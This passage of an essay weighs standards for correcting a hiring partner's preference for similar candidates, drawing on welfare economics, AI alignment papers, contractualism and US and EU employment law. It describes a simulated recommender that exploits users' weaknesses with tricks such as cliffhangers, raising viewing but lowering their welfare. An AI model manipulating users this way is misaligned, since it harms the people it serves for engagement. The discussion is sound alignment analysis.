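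Some people who give weight to considered preferences may also not hold the view being criticised. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. A lack of evidence about someone's purified preferences also would not prove that the person has none.

The disagreement is partly about which principle to give up. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which presents an impossibility result, sorts the field's methods by the axiom they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some assume that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context of the choice, which would require the firm to choose a single weight for the partner. Others assume consumer sovereignty, roughly that people's own choices decide what is good for them, which could allow a weight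 of 0.8 after conversations and 0.4 for files.

The critique seems right about tastes that change with the setting, but much weaker against plain errors. A firm can correct an interviewer's wrong forecast of retention without any theory of an inner self. Infante and colleagues would rather have policy help people make choices than satisfy their purified preferences. For the partner, that might mean giving her good files, work samples and conversations, then accepting her decision. This approach is attractive when a choice mainly affects the person making it, but the partner's choice determines who gets a job.

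### The employer and the role

Interviewers decide on an employer's behalf, so the employer's purpose is an obvious standard. If a bank's recruiter turns down a candidate who is half a unit more skilled to get more congenial company, the bank loses skill for the sake of the recruiter's pleasure. The partner is harder to overrule because she is one of the firm's owners, and she and her fellow partners may want a pleasant working life as well as profit. In the firms Rivera studied, fit was official policy, usually for the sake of retention. If that is a firm's only reason, it should drop the bonus the partner gives candidates like herself once it learns that they leave as soon as other hires do. It has a reason to keep the bonus if it wants to keep its partners happy.

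In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system that helps someone with a particular task should follow the norms appropriate to that role, rather than whatever the judge or the employer happens to want. People's preferences still matter as evidence of those norms. When annotators prefer a chatbot's harmless answer, for example, they are applying a standard of harmlessness, and a model trained on their choices learns an approximation of it. On this view, developers misunderstand such training when they describe it as recovering a reward function from someone's head.

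Suppose A-type and B-type interviewers disagree because each favours their own type. A system that learns preferences would try to satisfy both tastes, whereas one that learns the norms of the role would treat both sets of judgments as flawed evidence of what makes a good associate, which shouldn't depend on who is interviewing. Such a system would keep only part of the partner's criterion. It would disregard resemblance to the partner but still value staying considerate and level-headed at 2 a.m., because that would matter to any colleague.

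The proposal's weakness is that the people who hold a role usually write its norms, and in Rivera's firms they had included fit as a criterion. A system aligned with Priya's role as her firm defined it would have kept that criterion, although she thought fit should not count. To avoid this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would need to say that a firm can be wrong about what an interviewer's job properly requires. That is plausible, but someone would still have to decide what the job does require.

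### The applicants' side

So far, the applicants whom the partner turns down have had no say, except by being counted in Harsanyi's average. Contractualism would give them a say. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes it as a fair process in which people with different values deliberate and arrive at principles they all endorse. In one version, they look for a solution that nobody could reasonably reject.

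Applicants might partly accept a principle that lets interviewers favour people whose company they enjoy, since those who got the job would want bearable colleagues too. They would have a better case against it if "company I enjoy" mostly meant people who had learned to row or play squash at an expensive school, and a stronger one if most firms followed the same principle, because the same people would keep losing. They could also point out that the partner could get what she wants with less harm to applicants by hiring on skill and then choosing her late-night team from the associates she gets on with.

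To make the partner consider the applicants, Harsanyi would have her ask which rule she would prefer if she had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. His test often agrees with the contractualist one, but it adds up gains and losses, so a small pleasure for a great many partners could outweigh a serious loss to a few applicants. A contractualist would let those applicants object that the rule burdens them too much.

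No firm can gather thousands of applicants to deliberate about its interviews. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* recommends simpler approximations of such deliberation when time and information are short. A firm could survey past applicants about a proposed rule, or ask partners to consider it as though they were applying. The risk is that a partner may well imagine an applicant who went to her own university.

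### Job-relatedness in law

US law has a standard that binds firms whether or not they endorse it. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. An opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three steps that such claims now follow under the Civil Rights Act:

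1. The applicant shows that a particular practice has a disproportionate effect by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question" and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller effect.

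A challenge to the partner's preference for people like herself might fail at the first step, because non-rowers are not a protected group. They would have no claim of this kind unless the preference also shut out, say, more Black applicants than white ones. If it did, the outcome would depend on what "job related" means, which the statute doesn't define. Under the 1971 wording, the preference would probably fail, because the firm's own evidence shows no link between resemblance and skill. The Office of Legal Counsel argues for a far more lenient test, under which a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. A preference that keeps a partner content through long nights might well pass that test. The Office's main argument is that a strict test pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued.

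As of December 2026, the three steps are still in the statute, and an agency cannot repeal them, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, though federal enforcement has turned towards intentional discrimination. The agency that enforces the Act has sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). New rules on automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a Colorado employer sees a system's score for a candidate before or while deciding, the state will presume that the score materially influenced the decision (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). In the EU, amendments to the AI Act have delayed the obligations for certain high-risk employment systems by sixteen months, to 2 December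 2027 (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*). The same amendments widen the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Orrick, 2026, *EU AI Act Update*). That could help a firm that has to record a trait such as ethnicity before it can remove the trait's effect.

### Standards as labelled data

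Whichever standard a firm chooses, the firm has to give it to the system, because the system cannot separate a judge's values from the judge's errors using choices alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, suggest treating normative assumptions as labelled data points among a much larger amount of unlabelled behaviour. Many of these assumptions would be too obvious for most people to mention. One of their examples is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is bad.

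Other labels would record preferences about one's own preferences. Gorman and Armstrong give the examples of ranking moral values above tastes and of wanting to be rid of one's unconscious prejudices and fears. Wanting to be rid of unconscious prejudices would help an interviewer who had never noticed a liking for rowers, but it would not change the weight the partner gives them, because she knows about it. Ranking moral values above tastes would affect her only if she also believed that applicants morally deserve an equal chance. Her enjoyment would then count as a taste, and that belief would outrank it.

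A firm could also have interviewers look back at old verdicts and mark individual ones as mistakes. The system could then learn what those mistakes had in common and discount it elsewhere. Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out every assumption by hand would be prohibitively complex, and that people are often unaware of the assumptions they hold. They expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the system does, and revise them. Developers may also add assumptions without noticing, for example when they correct an "obvious" error in the data.

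A simulation in the same paper shows how much depends on the labels. A recommendation system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of each video concern things the user values, such as genre, and five concern tricks that work on the user, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. A system that knew both, and tried to get videos watched, succeeded about 77% of the time. It left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences succeeded only 46% of the time, but gave an average reward of about +3.

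The two distances enter the formula in the same way, so the viewing figures can't show whether a cliffhanger is a trick. Gorman and Armstrong labelled it one by deciding that only Δ_R affects the user's reward. If they had decided that people value cliffhangers for their own sake, the first system would have looked much better. The data also can't show whether the similarity weight is endorsed, and the partner would label it differently from an interviewer who regrets every rower.

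Gorman and Armstrong also warn that knowing people's weaknesses makes a system better at exploiting them. A recruitment agency that earned a fee for each hire and knew an interviewer's similarity weight could send candidates who shared the interviewer's hobbies.

### Where the standards agree

Cultural matching can come from different motives, and the standards differ more on some of them than on others. The table assumes that the judge and the firm know the facts.

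| Standard | Mistaking resemblance for skill | Enjoying the company of similar people | Disliking outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's reflection | Remove | Keep if the judge stands by it | Keep if the judge stands by it |
| Harsanyi's filter | Remove | Keep, and weigh against others' interests | Remove |
| The employer's purpose | Remove | Depends on what the employer wants | Depends on what the employer wants |
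| The norms of the role | Remove | Keep good company, remove resemblance | Remove |
| Applicants' claims | Remove | Depends on what applicants lose and what else the judge could do | Remove |

The legal test cuts across these columns, because it asks first whether a protected group loses out.

All five standards would remove a mistake about skill, so a firm can correct that kind of mistake without deciding which standard is right. Such mistakes may account for a good deal of what Rivera described. The standards give different results for the partner, who isn't mistaken about anything. Her own reflection would keep the full 0.8, while the norms of the role would keep only whatever part of it reflects qualities that other colleagues would value too.

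The firm can find out how large that part is by having colleagues who don't resemble her spend time with the same candidates. If they enjoy the same people, she has been responding to a quality that is acceptable as a criterion for the role. If only she enjoys them, the firm has to choose between her judgement and the requirements of the role. She can fairly argue that she will be the one working with them at 2 a.m., and the applicants can reply that she could pick her late-night team after the firm has hired.
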